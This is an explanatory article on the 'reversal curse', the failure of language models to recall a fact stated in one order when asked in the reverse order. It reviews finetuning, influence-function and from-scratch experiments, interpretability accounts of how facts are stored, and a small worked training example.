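# Can language models recall a fact from both directions? One-way knowledge and the reversal curse

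## What it means to know a fact from one direction only

The reversal curse is a failure of large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model that learns a fact from text stating it in one order cannot answer a question that runs in the other order. The usual example comes from *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which named the effect. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, correctly answered that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but failed to name Tom Cruise when asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. GPT-4 was also far better at naming celebrities' parents in general than at naming the celebrity children of those parents.

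In November 2023, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2023) used the same two questions to show how strange the models' stored knowledge is. He said in *Intro to Large Language Models*, a recorded talk for a general audience, that "this knowledge is weird and it's kind of one-dimensional", according to the machine transcript that Fafadalilian posted as *Andrej_Karpathy_voice*. He added that one almost has to ask for it from a certain direction.

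Karpathy meant that a question could reach the fact from the Cruise end but not from the Pfeiffer end. "One-way" might have been more exact, because "dimension" and "direction" also have technical senses in this field, which make his phrase easy to misread. A language model represents each piece of text internally as a vector, a list of perhaps thousands of numbers, and each number is a dimension in the mathematical sense. Researchers also speak of directions in activation space, meaning lines along which the vectors vary with some property, such as whether a sentence is in French. The one-way access Karpathy described would be just as odd if the vectors were twice as long. His earlier reaction to the paper points to the same reading. As the newsletter Ben's Bites paraphrased it in *LLM suffer from the Reversal Curse*, models learn a thing in the "direction" of the text in which it occurred,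 and may not generalise when a question comes from elsewhere.

### How a fact gets into a model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Karpathy's example, in Fafadalilian's transcript, is "cat sat on a", after which the network might put 97% on "mat". To write an answer, the model picks a token, adds it to the text and predicts again. Models that predict each token only from the ones before it are autoregressive, and the probability they give to a whole text is the product of the single steps. For three tokens:

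p(x₁x₂x₃) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁x₂)

Training adjusts the network's numerical weights, or parameters, to raise the probability of each next token in the training text. For the sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer", this raises the probability of "Mary", then "Lee", then "Pfeiffer", each given the words before it. The reverse question depends on the probability of "Tom Cruise" given "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is". Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, stress that these are two different conditional probabilities, and that training on the sentence directly raises only the first.

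A model can assign a high probability to a fact stated in one order and a low probability to the same fact in the other order without breaking any rule of probability. Bayes' theorem converts p(B | A) into p(A | B) when both describe the same joint event, but here they describe two different strings of text, one with Cruise first and one with Pfeiffer first. If learning one order helps with the other at all, it must be because of how the network stores what it learned or because of other text in its training.

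A model can draw on a fact from its weights or from its context, which is the text it is currently processing, including the user's prompt. The weights don't hold a full copy of the training text that the model could search from either end. Karpathy's example is a version of Meta's Llama 2 whose weights fill a 140-gigabyte file, though it was trained on roughly 10 terabytes of text.

Berglund and colleagues report that GPT-4 can easily infer that B is A when the prompt states that A is B. The difficulty appears when the fact has to come from the model's weights, so it isn't a problem with working out what "mother" implies about "son". *How to do your own test of the Reversal Curse* recommends asking the two questions in separate conversations. In a single conversation, the answer to the first question would put the fact into the context and give away the answer to the second.

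Facts enter the weights in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, mostly from the internet. Finetuning then continues the training on a much smaller set of text that people have chosen, usually conversations that turn the model into an assistant. Finetuning is also useful for research on reversal, because an experimenter who finetunes a model on facts about invented people knows which sentences it was trained on and in which order they put the names. Outsiders don't know either of these things about the sentences on Cruise's mother in GPT-4's pretraining data.

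Nearly all of these models are transformers, which alternate between attention layers and feed-forward layers. Each token's position has a vector that the layers update in turn. An attention layer moves information between positions, and in an autoregressive model a position can take in information from earlier positions but not from later ones. A feed-forward layer works on each position separately, responding to patterns in its vector and adding information to it. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. Neel Nanda, who studies how such networks work internally, sketched in a 2023 thread how this might happen for Cruise. Early attention copies the information that the previous token was "Tom" to the position of "Cruise", and a feed-forward neuron there responds to the combination by pushing the output towards "Mary". Nanda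 offered no measurements for this intuition, but it gives a fair idea of how the two kinds of layer work together.

### Facts and their inverses

One can write a simple fact as an entity A, a relation R and a second entity B, for example (Tom Cruise, has as mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer). The inverse relation R⁻¹ holds from B to A exactly when R holds from A to B, so the inverse of "has as mother" is "is the mother of". Jeon and colleagues define the task this way: a model trained on A R B succeeds at reversal if it can then predict A from B and R⁻¹.

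Whether a question counts as forward or reverse depends on the order in which the source text names the two entities, not on the relation between them. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) treats the entity named first as the subject of the fact and the later one as its object. A forward question gives the subject and asks for the object, and a reverse question gives the object and asks for the subject. If a model were trained only on the sentence "Mary Lee Pfeiffer is the mother of Tom Cruise", asking for Cruise's mother would be the reverse question. If it were trained on both orders, neither question would test reversal. Berglund and colleagues suspect that text naming the parent first is rarer in GPT-4's pretraining data than text naming the child first, but they had no access to that data and call their conclusions about real celebrities tentative.

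Most of the literature shortens this to "A is B" and "B is A". As soon as the paper appeared, readers objected that "B is A" often does not follow from "A is B". In the comments on *The Reversal Curse* (2023), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, one reader pointed out that "Socrates is a man" places Socrates in a group, so the sentence can't be reversed. Another suggested using the article to distinguish the two cases, since "the composer" implies identity and "a man" implies membership. Under Berglund, Tong and colleagues' post *LLMs trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A"*, a commenter added that when "A mothered B" is true, "B mothered A" is almost certainly false. A model that swapped A and B in every sentence would make many errors.

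Whether a statement stays true when its two names are swapped depends on the relation. Marriage is symmetric, which makes it its own inverse, so swapping the names is enough to reverse the fact. If Marie Curie was married to Pierre Curie, then Pierre was married to Marie.

Berglund and colleagues use the invented fact that Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. "Composed" is not symmetric, but it still follows that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. A named work normally has one composer, so the question "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?" has one right answer. The forward question, "What did Uriah Hawthorne compose?", may have several, since Hawthorne might have written other pieces.

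"Was born in" also has an inverse, since if Édith Piaf was born in Paris, then Paris is the birthplace of Édith Piaf. But the question "Who was born in Paris?" has a huge number of right answers. A model that had learned about Piaf could correctly reply "Claude Monet", and a grader who expected Piaf would wrongly record a failure of recall. The reverse question does work for the relation that Jeon and colleagues use, "the capital of France is Paris", because Paris is the capital of only one country.

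A valid reverse question gives the second entity, asks for the first under the inverse relation, and has the first entity as its only correct answer. Other questions cannot show that a model knows a fact in only one direction. If several answers are correct, failing to give the expected one may not indicate a gap in knowledge. If the swapped statement does not follow from the original, the model should not produce it, and a test that expected it to would be measuring what Jeon and colleagues call over-reversal. The objection that "is" has many meanings does not apply to a well-built test. A Language Log reader pointed out that asking for *the* composer of a named work is unambiguous, and that a system able to reason about such sentences would distinguish the reversible ones from the others.

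The Cruise example does not fully meet the standard. "Son" is narrower than the true inverse of "mother", and the question has only one answer if Pfeiffer had only one son. Other texts also call her by other names. One of the paper's authors conceded in the discussion under Berglund and colleagues' post that the example was not well chosen. OpenAI may also have finetuned GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about individuals, which could make it avoid answering a question about someone who is not famous.

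Even a description that looks unique may fit more than one person. An early version of the paper's abstract used "Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany". A Language Log reader remarked that this is true only if the count starts with the present Federal Republic. If it starts at unification in 1871, the ninth chancellor was Friedrich Ebert. A later version of the abstract replaces Scholz with Valentina Tereshkova, the first woman to travel to space.

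Researchers can make sure a question has only one answer by combining details that many people share until only one person fits them all. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), a series of experiments on invented biographies, a typical reverse question is who was born on a given day in Princeton, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta in Menlo Park. Calderon and colleagues instead filter facts taken from Wikipedia. They have a language model with access to Google Search try every question, and they discard a fact if any of its questions gets more than one answer or needs clarification. About 2,200 of 5,000 candidate facts remained.

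Another test works even when a question has no single answer. A coauthor of the reversal paper argued in the same online discussion that a model can learn something from even an irreversible relation. Someone who reads that A mothered B learns that the two are connected, so A should become more likely when B comes up. For a model that has learned that the person named n fits the description d, the test compares P(n | d), the probability it gives to the correct name after the description, with P(nᵣ | d), the probability it gives to a random name nᵣ. Berglund and colleagues formally define the reversal curse as the first being no higher than the second. This is a stronger claim than that the model answers incorrectly, because even a slight tendency towards the right name would refute it.

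### Four readings of the failure

Calderon and colleagues define knowing a fact by how a model behaves. A model *encodes* a fact if it can reproduce it in at least one setting like the original, for instance when given the source passage up to the missing name. It *knows* the fact only if it correctly answers every question about it, forward and reverse and in different wordings. For both definitions, the model must be correct in more than half of its gradable attempts at each prompt or question. By these definitions, a model that completes the passage and answers the forward questions but fails the reverse ones encodes the fact without knowing it. They also distinguish recall, where the model must produce the answer unaided, from recognition, where it picks the answer from a list.

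There are four competing views of the gap. Nanda holds that training builds a one-way lookup from A to B, and that going from B to A would need a separate entry, which training never created. Calderon and colleagues argue that the weights do contain the link, but that models fail to recall it when starting from B, even though they can recognise the answer when they see it. Others, including Jeon and colleagues, attribute the gap to left-to-right prediction or to the order of the training text, and find that changing the training method or the data can reduce or remove it. The fourth view is that one-way recall is ordinary, since people also struggle to say the alphabet backwards, and mostly harmless, since the facts people care about tend to appear in both orders.

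A wrong answer to a reverse question fits the first two views equally well, so part of the dispute depends on evidence from inside the model. One source is knowledge editing, in which researchers change a single fact in a trained model. If forward and reverse questions draw on one shared record, an edit made through the forward question should also change the reverse answer. If the model keeps a separate entry for each direction, the reverse answer should stay the same. The other source is measurement of the model's internal activations, often with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read information out of them. A shared record should produce similar activations whichever question retrieves it. Both kinds of evidence need careful interpretation. Calderon and colleagues studied only behaviour, partly because they could not see inside the leading commercial models and partly because they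 consider it an open question whether internal methods reliably capture what a model has encoded.

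## Experiments showing that recall follows the order of the training text

The first experiments on reversal date from 2023, and their results apply to the models of that year: OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the first generation of Meta's Llama. Berglund and colleagues finetuned models on specially prepared sentences in two experiments and questioned models about real celebrities in a third. Two other groups found the same effect at about the same time, one by estimating how strongly a single training text affects a model's answers, and the other by training small models from scratch on invented biographies.

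### Invented celebrities

Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 make up names and descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington and "the director of *A Journey Through Time*", then paired them at random, with each description fitting only one person. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), a later study that reused the dataset, explains that random pairing prevents the facts from contradicting the pretraining data or leaking from it.

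The facts came in three sets of 30. Sentences in the first set always put the name before the description, and sentences in the second put the description first. The third set stated each fact in both orders, in separate documents. The authors never tested the models on this third set, but included it to show the models that such facts can appear in either order. Each fact had 30 paraphrases for each order in which it appeared, and the paraphrases kept that order. This made 3,600 short documents in all. The authors included paraphrases because the same group had found earlier that rewording a fact helps a model use it beyond the exact sentence it learned.

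The experiment used finetuned GPT-3 models of four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, and tested each fact with ten prompts not seen in training. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected name or description exactly. The table gives the results for the largest model and for a small model finetuned on a bigger version of the dataset.

| Model and data | Order in the training text | Forward questions | Reverse questions |
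|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters, 30 facts per set | Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters, 30 facts per set | Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| GPT-3, 350 million parameters, 100 facts per set | Name first | 9.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3, 350 million parameters, 100 facts per set | Description first | 99.9% | 0.0% |

For the same type of question, the largest model's accuracy depended on the order of its training sentences. When asked to name the person who fitted a description, it was right 96.7% of the time if the training sentences had put the description first, and never if they had put the name first. When asked for the description that went with a name, it was right 50.0% of the time if the name had come first and 0.1% of the time if the description had. The 50.0% is lower than the 96.7% partly because a description is harder to reproduce word for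 word than a name.

A score of zero is worse than guessing, since picking one of the 30 correct names at random would succeed 3.3% of the time. The models probably did worse than chance because they had also learned 30 other names that came after descriptions in training. A model that answers every description with one of those names will always be wrong about the facts it learned name first.

"The Reversal Curse" also tests the curse as the paper formally defines it, by comparing probabilities. For each name-first fact, the paper gives the model ten prompts containing the description and compares the average log-probability of the correct name with that of a randomly chosen wrong one. (A log-probability is the logarithm of a probability, and the closer it is to zero, the likelier the name.) The test covered all four model sizes, with three finetuning runs each. In one run of the largest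 model, the correct name averaged −10.47 and the wrong one −10.28. None of the 12 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and in 11 of them the correct name was slightly less likely. With 30 facts per run, these tests could miss a small effect, but the averages don't suggest that the models favored the correct name.

Berglund and colleagues do not rest their case on logic alone. A language model learns to predict what people write, so it could in principle have worked out that B is A and still not write it. Their argument is that the reversed sentence is something people *do* write. Authors vary the order of names and descriptions, often within one document. If a body of text D contains "n is d", then "d is n" is more likely to occur in it than a sentence that joins some random description d′ to some random name n′:

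P_D(d is n) > P_D(d′ is n′)

A model that had learned this regularity in pretraining would assign a higher probability to the reversed sentence after training on the original. The finetuned models did not, even when their training data included the third set of facts as examples of it.

The 30 paraphrases in the same order could themselves be evidence about order. A model that treated its training text as a fair sample might learn that the description of Daphne Barrington never comes before her name. The third set of facts weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a model could still learn the order separately for each celebrity.

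### Remedies that failed

Each set had only thirty facts, and the models might have needed more data or different settings. Berglund and colleagues therefore varied the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, and the batch size, the number of examples used in each update. They tried 20 combinations on the smallest GPT-3 model and 12 on the 7-billion-parameter Llama model. Reverse accuracy stayed near zero throughout. Larger models did no better than small ones.

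The larger dataset in the table had 100 facts per set and 100 paraphrases of each fact, about 40,000 documents in total. In the description-first half of this test, the model answered almost all forward questions correctly but no reverse questions. In the name-first half, it answered only 9.8% correctly even in the trained order, which the authors attribute to the greater variety of phrasings, so its failure in reverse is weaker evidence of the reversal curse.

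They also tried prompt tuning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a short sequence of artificial input vectors placed before the text. They used it to teach Llama, in 30 wordings, that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*. Then they measured how well the model predicted her name after the matching description and after unrelated ones. The matching description did not improve its predictions.

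The third experiment replaced descriptions of people with instructions. Instructions in one dataset had the form "Answer <question> with <answer>", and those in the other had the form "Answer with <answer> when you see <question>". A typical question was what the model's favourite book had been as a child, with *Charlotte's Web* as the answer. Each dataset had 1,100 such pairs. For 1,000 of them, the training data also contained the question followed by its answer, as an example of following the instruction. The test used the remaining 100 pairs.

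Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters scored above 80% when the instruction had put the question first, and below 7% when it had put the answer first. Even those few correct answers were probably luck, because the answers are related in meaning to their questions, and a model that gives any plausible answer from its training data will sometimes be right. The models had trained on a thousand worked examples of following answer-first instructions, but they still could not follow the other hundred.

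Other researchers confirmed the basic result. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) also reports 0% for Llama on a reversal task. Some later remedies worked, but they changed the training method or the order of the text. For example, *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trains a model on each text both forwards and backwards. Using more facts, more paraphrases or larger models without changing the order did not help.

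A reasonable objection to both finetuning experiments is that the models learned the new facts only after pretraining, and these facts may not be stored in the weights in the same form as facts learned during pretraining.

### The same fact in the prompt

The GPT-3 models could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues repeated the test of invented celebrities on these models without finetuning. The prompt gave three solved examples, then stated a fact in one order and asked for it in the other. Every model scored 100% in both directions, except that the smallest scored 96.67% when the prompt put the description before the name.

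A model with 350 million parameters could reverse a fact given in its prompt, but a model 500 times larger could not reverse the same kind of fact after being finetuned on it.

The prompt test is easy, though. The sentence that answers the question comes just before it and contains only one name, so a model could succeed by copying that name without using the relation. The result therefore provides little evidence about how well GPT-3 reasons about inverse relations.

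### Celebrities and their parents

Invented facts give an experimenter control, but they leave open whether the effect matters for anything a model has learned in the ordinary way. For that, Berglund and colleagues took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb and asked GPT-4 for their parents. It identified 79% of them, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. (A thousand people have 2,000 parents, and 1,573 is 79% of that.)

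They then asked GPT-4 to name a child of each parent. Because a correct reply might name the celebrity's brother or sister, they asked ten times and counted a success if the celebrity's name came up at least once. GPT-4 succeeded for 33% of the pairs, but the paper's chart gives 28%. For GPT-3.5, the chart shows the average over the ten attempts. If it does the same for GPT-4, that would explain the lower figure.

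The 79% and the 33%, which are often quoted together, have different denominators. The first is a share of all the parents, and the second is a share of the pairs that GPT-4 had supplied. Its forward score on those pairs is 100% by construction, so this way of choosing pairs favours the forward direction. Starting from a list of parents and keeping the pairs for which GPT-4 could name the child would have made the reverse score 100% instead. The rule of one success in ten favours the reverse direction, because it gives credit for a name that the model produces only occasionally.

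Finetuning to protect people's privacy may also have lowered GPT-4's score, as may the prompt, which told the model to say "I don't know" when it had no answer and included an example of doing so. The authors therefore tested Llama models that had not been finetuned as assistants and so had never learned to refuse, measuring the probability that each model assigned to the correct name. All of them were much better at naming the parent than the child, and GPT-3.5 showed the same gap, so refusals cannot account for the pattern across models.

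Other doubts about this experiment remain. The paper acknowledges that a slightly different prompt might raise the scores. Some of the parents also have very common names, which makes reverse questions harder for a reason unrelated to the order of the training text. One example in the prompt gives Sarah Johnson as the mother of the actor Aaron Taylor-Johnson, but a question asking for a child of Sarah Johnson doesn't specify which Sarah Johnson is meant.

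Outsiders cannot check whether GPT-4's pretraining data name the parent first less often than the child, which is the largest gap in the evidence. Golovneva and colleagues argue that even trillions of words of training text will contain many facts in only one order, because mentions follow Zipf's law, under which a few things come up constantly and most come up rarely. This makes the explanation plausible for the parents of celebrities, but the experiment can't confirm it.

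### How much a single training text moves an answer

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) was published by the AI company Anthropic a month before the reversal paper. The researchers originally set out to find which pretraining texts were most responsible for a given model output, not to study reversal. They used influence functions, which estimate how the output would change if one more text were added to the training data.

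Suppose training finds the weights θ that minimise the average loss L over N texts, where a low loss means that the model predicts a text well. Now add a text z_m with a small weight ε:

θ*(ε) = the θ that minimises (1/N) Σ L(z_i, θ) + ε L(z_m, θ)

As ε grows from zero, the best weights shift a little, and with them any quantity f that depends on the weights. Here f is the log-probability of a particular answer to a particular prompt. The influence of z_m on f is the rate of that change:

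influence = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z_m, θ*)

The first factor describes how much each weight affects the answer. The middle factor is the inverse of H, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, and it accounts for how much changing the weights would raise the loss on the rest of the training data. The last factor describes how the loss on the added text depends on each weight, and therefore the direction in which training on that text would change the weights. A high positive score means that adding the text would make the answer more likely. Nobody can compute H⁻¹ exactly for a model with billions of weights, so Grosse and colleagues used an approximation and considered only the feed-forward layers.

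They applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. One test case was "The first President of the United States was George Washington", with f as the log-probability of "George Washington". The most influential training texts all contained Washington's name and a phrase like "first President of the United States". In every case they show, the phrase came before the name. For the larger models, this held even though the wording varied a good deal.

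To test whether word order matters, researchers wrote texts about things that do not exist. They measured each text's influence, meaning how much training on it would raise the probability of "Zorald Pfaff" after "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was". Reworded texts kept their influence as long as the meaning stayed the same and Pfaff's name came last. Texts without his name had almost none. When the name came first, as in "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia", the influence fell sharply, though not to zero.

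The researchers then deleted the part about the presidency from the reversed sentence, and the sentence's influence did not change. That influence had come only from the appearance of the string "Zorald Pfaff", which makes the name a little more likely anywhere. The model would have learned nothing from the reversed sentence about who was president. A test with an invented substance called gleem, made of "hydrogenium and oxium", gave the same result.

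The effect appeared in translation as well as in statements of fact. For a prompt that asked for a translation from English into Mandarin, the 100 most influential training texts mostly had English passages followed by their Mandarin versions. Grosse and colleagues report that swapping the two languages in these texts reduced their influence by at least a factor of ten. The drop was smaller in an example they print in full, from 0.116 to 0.030, but the Mandarin sentences with no English at all scored 0.020, so putting the English second added little influence.

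They suggest this happens because a model represents the words it has already read in its lower layers and forms its detailed prediction of the next words in its upper layers. Learning about Pfaff as the answer to a question would then change different weights from learning about him as the subject of a sentence.

This evidence partly answers the objection to finetuning, because it concerns the weights that pretraining produced. But the method only describes the effect of tiny changes to the final weights. Grosse and colleagues point out that a model might learn to generalise across word orders through larger reorganisations during training, which the method would not detect. The method also estimates what a model would learn from a text rather than testing it directly. Nobody trained a model on the sentence about Pfaff and then asked it who had been president of Astrobia.

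### Models trained from scratch on invented biographies

The most tightly controlled results come from Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models*, published within days of the reversal paper. They wrote the pretraining data themselves instead of adding facts to a finished model. The data were biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. Each biography had six sentences, one for each attribute, drawn from about 50 templates per attribute, and the person's name always came at the start.

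*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) adapts the same dataset and lists its advantages. No fact in the dataset follows from any other, so a model cannot answer a recall question by reasoning from other facts. The experimenter controls how often and in what form each fact appears. According to earlier research, small models trained on these biographies also store and use facts much as large language models do. If that is right, we can learn something about large models by studying these small ones.

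Allen-Zhu and Li trained the models on everyone's biography. They also trained them on reverse questions and their answers for half of the people, then tested them on the other half. This addresses the concern about prompts more thoroughly than any choice of wording could, because the models had already been trained on the same kinds of questions about up to 50,000 people. In some runs they added the questions after pretraining, and in others they mixed them in from the beginning.

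When the training text had five differently worded biographies per person, with the sentences in shuffled order, a model trained on forward questions about half of the people answered them for the rest with an average accuracy above 96.6%. Accuracy was close to zero on all ten kinds of reverse question. These ranged from asking for a full name given a birth date to the easiest kind, which listed all six of a person's attributes and asked only for the first name. Random guessing among the dataset's 400 first names would be right about once in 400 tries.

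As a check, the researchers moved the name later in the biographies. In one version it first appeared in the second sentence, in another in the third, and in another at the end, after all the attributes. Accuracy on the same questions improved. These were no longer reverse questions, because the training text now put at least one attribute before the name. The check shows that the models could learn to identify a person from a description, and that the position of the name had been the obstacle.

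In some versions of the biographies, every sentence began with the person's full name, as in "Anya was born on this date. Anya grew up in Princeton. Anya studied at MIT." The birth date then came before the second mention of the name, but reverse accuracy stayed near zero. Allen-Zhu and Li found an improvement only when an attribute preceded the name's *first* appearance. A plausible explanation is that once the name is in the context, the model can predict its next occurrence by copying it, without learning which birth date goes with whom. If so, a web page that mentions someone's name before and after a fact may improve reverse recall less than one would expect.

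The researchers repeated the experiment with up to 5 million people, billions of possible wordings for each biography, and models built on the GPT-2, Llama and Mistral designs, and the results hardly changed. They conclude that language models "cannot perform inverse knowledge search, period", and attribute this to left-to-right training.

That is stronger than the evidence allows. Their largest models were about 5.5 times the size of the smallest GPT-2, so they were a few hundred times smaller than the GPT-3 model that Berglund and colleagues finetuned. Their text was also far more uniform than the internet, which states many facts in both orders, and a model trained on it might learn from them that facts can be turned around. One study used large models and the other controlled pretraining, so each partly makes up for the other's limitation, but neither trained a large model from scratch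 on text whose order was controlled.

### *Pride and Prejudice* in reverse

*Physics of Language Models* reports a test of GPT-4 from the summer of 2023. The model was given single sentences from Jane Austen's novels and asked for the sentence after or the sentence before. On 2,873 pairs of neighbouring sentences from *Pride and Prejudice*, it produced the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the preceding one 0.8% of the time.

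The paper offers this only as an illustration, because GPT-4's pretraining data could not be inspected. But every copy of a novel prints the sentences in the same order, so we can be fairly sure which order GPT-4 read them in. Privacy can't explain the gap either, because Elizabeth Bennet is a fictional character. The test's weakness is that it measures recitation of memorised text. Consecutive sentences in a novel don't have inverse relations to each other as a mother and son do, and few people who know a book by heart could recite it backwards.

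People also find such tasks hard, so Allen-Zhu and Li looked for one that people find easy. They took 2,244 common four-character Chinese idioms and had the models fill in a missing character. The reverse task is to fill in the first character from the other three. They estimate that an average Chinese person with a middle-school education would get more than 80% right, and they report that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had great difficulty with such reverse tasks. GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3 still failed on examples of reverse search in May 2024, and Calderon and colleagues have since found that newer models also have trouble recalling facts in reverse.

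The Bible was an exception. GPT-4 could often give the verse before a given one, usually by writing out intermediate steps. It first recalled the number of the verse, say 9:5, then subtracted one and recalled the text of 9:4. Bibles and commentaries print verse numbers sometimes before the text and sometimes after it, so the model had learned to go from verse to number as well as from number to verse. None of the steps therefore required it to recall anything in reverse.

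## The view that a fact is stored as a one-way lookup

The one-way lookup Nanda proposes works like a printed phone book, where finding a number from a name takes seconds but finding a name from a number could mean reading the whole book.

If this view is right, we should expect the near-zero scores, and a model that could reverse its facts would need explaining. Studies of how transformers retrieve facts support the view, as does a mathematical analysis of how training changes their weights.

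### From a name to an answer

To complete "Tom Cruise's mother is", a network has to recognise Cruise among all possible names and connect him to one of many possible continuations. Nanda considers both steps hard, and adds that the connection must happen at a single token position, so early attention first has to join "Tom" to "Cruise".

In Nanda's sketch, the neuron that responds to the full name writes three pieces of information into the vector at that position: the answer's first token is "Mary", its second is "Lee", and its third is "Pfeiffer". The first piece goes directly to the output. Later attention layers move the other two to the positions where the model predicts those tokens.

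Every step depends on Cruise's name already being in the text. If the prompt contains only "Mary Lee Pfeiffer", nothing activates the neuron that responds to "Tom Cruise" by writing "Mary". To answer the reverse question, the model would need attention to join the three parts of Pfeiffer's name and a different neuron to respond to them by writing "Tom".

### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

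Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, had already described feed-forward layers as lookup tables of roughly this kind. For a vector x at some position, such a layer computes

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

K and V are matrices of trained weights, and in the simplest case f replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row kᵢ of K is a key, and the corresponding row vᵢ of V is its value. When x matches a key, the product x · kᵢ is large, and the layer adds a large amount of vᵢ. Feed-forward layers contain about two thirds of a typical transformer's weights.

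The researchers sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. For each key, they collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated it most strongly. Graduate students then looked for patterns in these texts and found at least one for every key. Texts for keys in the lower layers often ended in the same word, such as "substitutes", while those for keys in the upper layers more often shared a subject, such as television shows.

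In the upper layers, the token a value favoured most matched the token that followed the text that most strongly activated its key in up to 3.5% of cases. This rate is low, but a random token would match in only 0.0004% of cases. Keys therefore respond to a stretch of text, and at least some values favour the token that comes next. This is one way the weights could come to reflect the order of the training text.

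The patterns in this study were mostly phrases and topics, though, and few involved facts about named people. A single neuron also doesn't usually determine the output. A typical input activated hundreds of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual neuron in it. An "entry" for Tom Cruise is probably a pattern spread over many neurons. Such a pattern can still work in only one direction, because adding up many contributions that all start from Cruise's name doesn't produce one that starts from his mother's.

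Researchers still use this description. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares these memories with the features produced by sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to break a model's activations into readable parts. It finds the memories almost as easy to interpret.

### How GPT-2 and GPT-J retrieve a fact

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced the whole process of recalling a fact in two models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). They gave each model about 1,200 incomplete sentences that it could complete correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (Apple).

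The process starts at the last token of the subject's name, here "Music". Early feed-forward layers add information about the subject to that token's vector. To measure this, the researchers converted the vector into its 50 most likely tokens and measured what share appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This share rose through the layers to nearly half. For Iron Man, GPT-2's list included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Switching off ten consecutive early feed-forward layers cut the share by about 88% on average, while switching off attention layers cut it by less than 30%.

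Attention then carries the relation, "is owned by", to the last position in the sentence, where the model makes its prediction. In higher layers, attention uses the relation to pick the right attribute out of the subject's vector. The researchers located these transfers by preventing the last position from attending to particular words over a few layers at a time. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the greatest effect in earlier layers.

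For 68.2% of the sentences given to GPT-2, the final answer was the top token in the output of at least one attention layer. That answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so attention was selecting it from many candidates.

This is more complicated than Nanda's sketch, because the early layers write many facts about a subject at once and later attention extracts the relevant one. But it suggests the same reason for the failure in reverse. Training changes what the layers write at a position only if that helps to predict later tokens. If Pfeiffer's name has always come at the end of the sentence, the early layers have not been trained to write "Cruise" at her position, so later attention has nothing to extract. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) similarly suggests that while a model learns "A is B", the tokens of B are not yet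 in its context, so the updates do not reach them. The paper does not test this hypothesis.

Geva and colleagues used only forward questions that the models answered correctly. Their results are good evidence for a path from subject to attribute, but they can't rule out one from attribute to subject.

Models also differ in where they store facts. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the importance of early feed-forward layers in GPT-type models, but finds that models based on Alibaba's Qwen rely more on their attention layers. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes recall as the sum of several mechanisms. These findings do not make retrieval symmetric, because attention weights, like feed-forward layers, can map a subject to an attribute. The 2023 study found such a mapping in 30.2% of the cases in which GPT-2's attention extracted the answer,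 and in 39.3% for GPT-J.

### A worked example with four tokens

A very small model shows why training on one direction can leave the other unchanged. It has four tokens, A, B, C and D, and a table W of scores. W(A, B) is the score for B as the token after A, and the model turns each row of scores into probabilities:

p(B | A) = exp W(A, B) / [exp W(A, A) + exp W(A, B) + exp W(A, C) + exp W(A, D)]

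All scores start at zero, so every probability is 0.25. We then train the model once on "A B", with a learning rate of 1 and the loss −log p(B | A). Gradient descent raises the correct token's score by 1 minus its current probability and lowers the score of each other token in the row by its own current probability. B's score rises by 0.75, and the other three each fall by 0.25.

| Token given | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C | Score for D |
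|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The new probability of B after A is

p(B | A) = e^0.75 / (e^0.75 + 3e^−0.25) ≈ 2.117 / 4.453 ≈ 0.48

Row B has not changed, so p(A | B) is still 0.25. A second step raises p(B | A) to about 0.65, and further steps bring it arbitrarily close to 1. None of these steps changes row B, because the loss does not depend on it.

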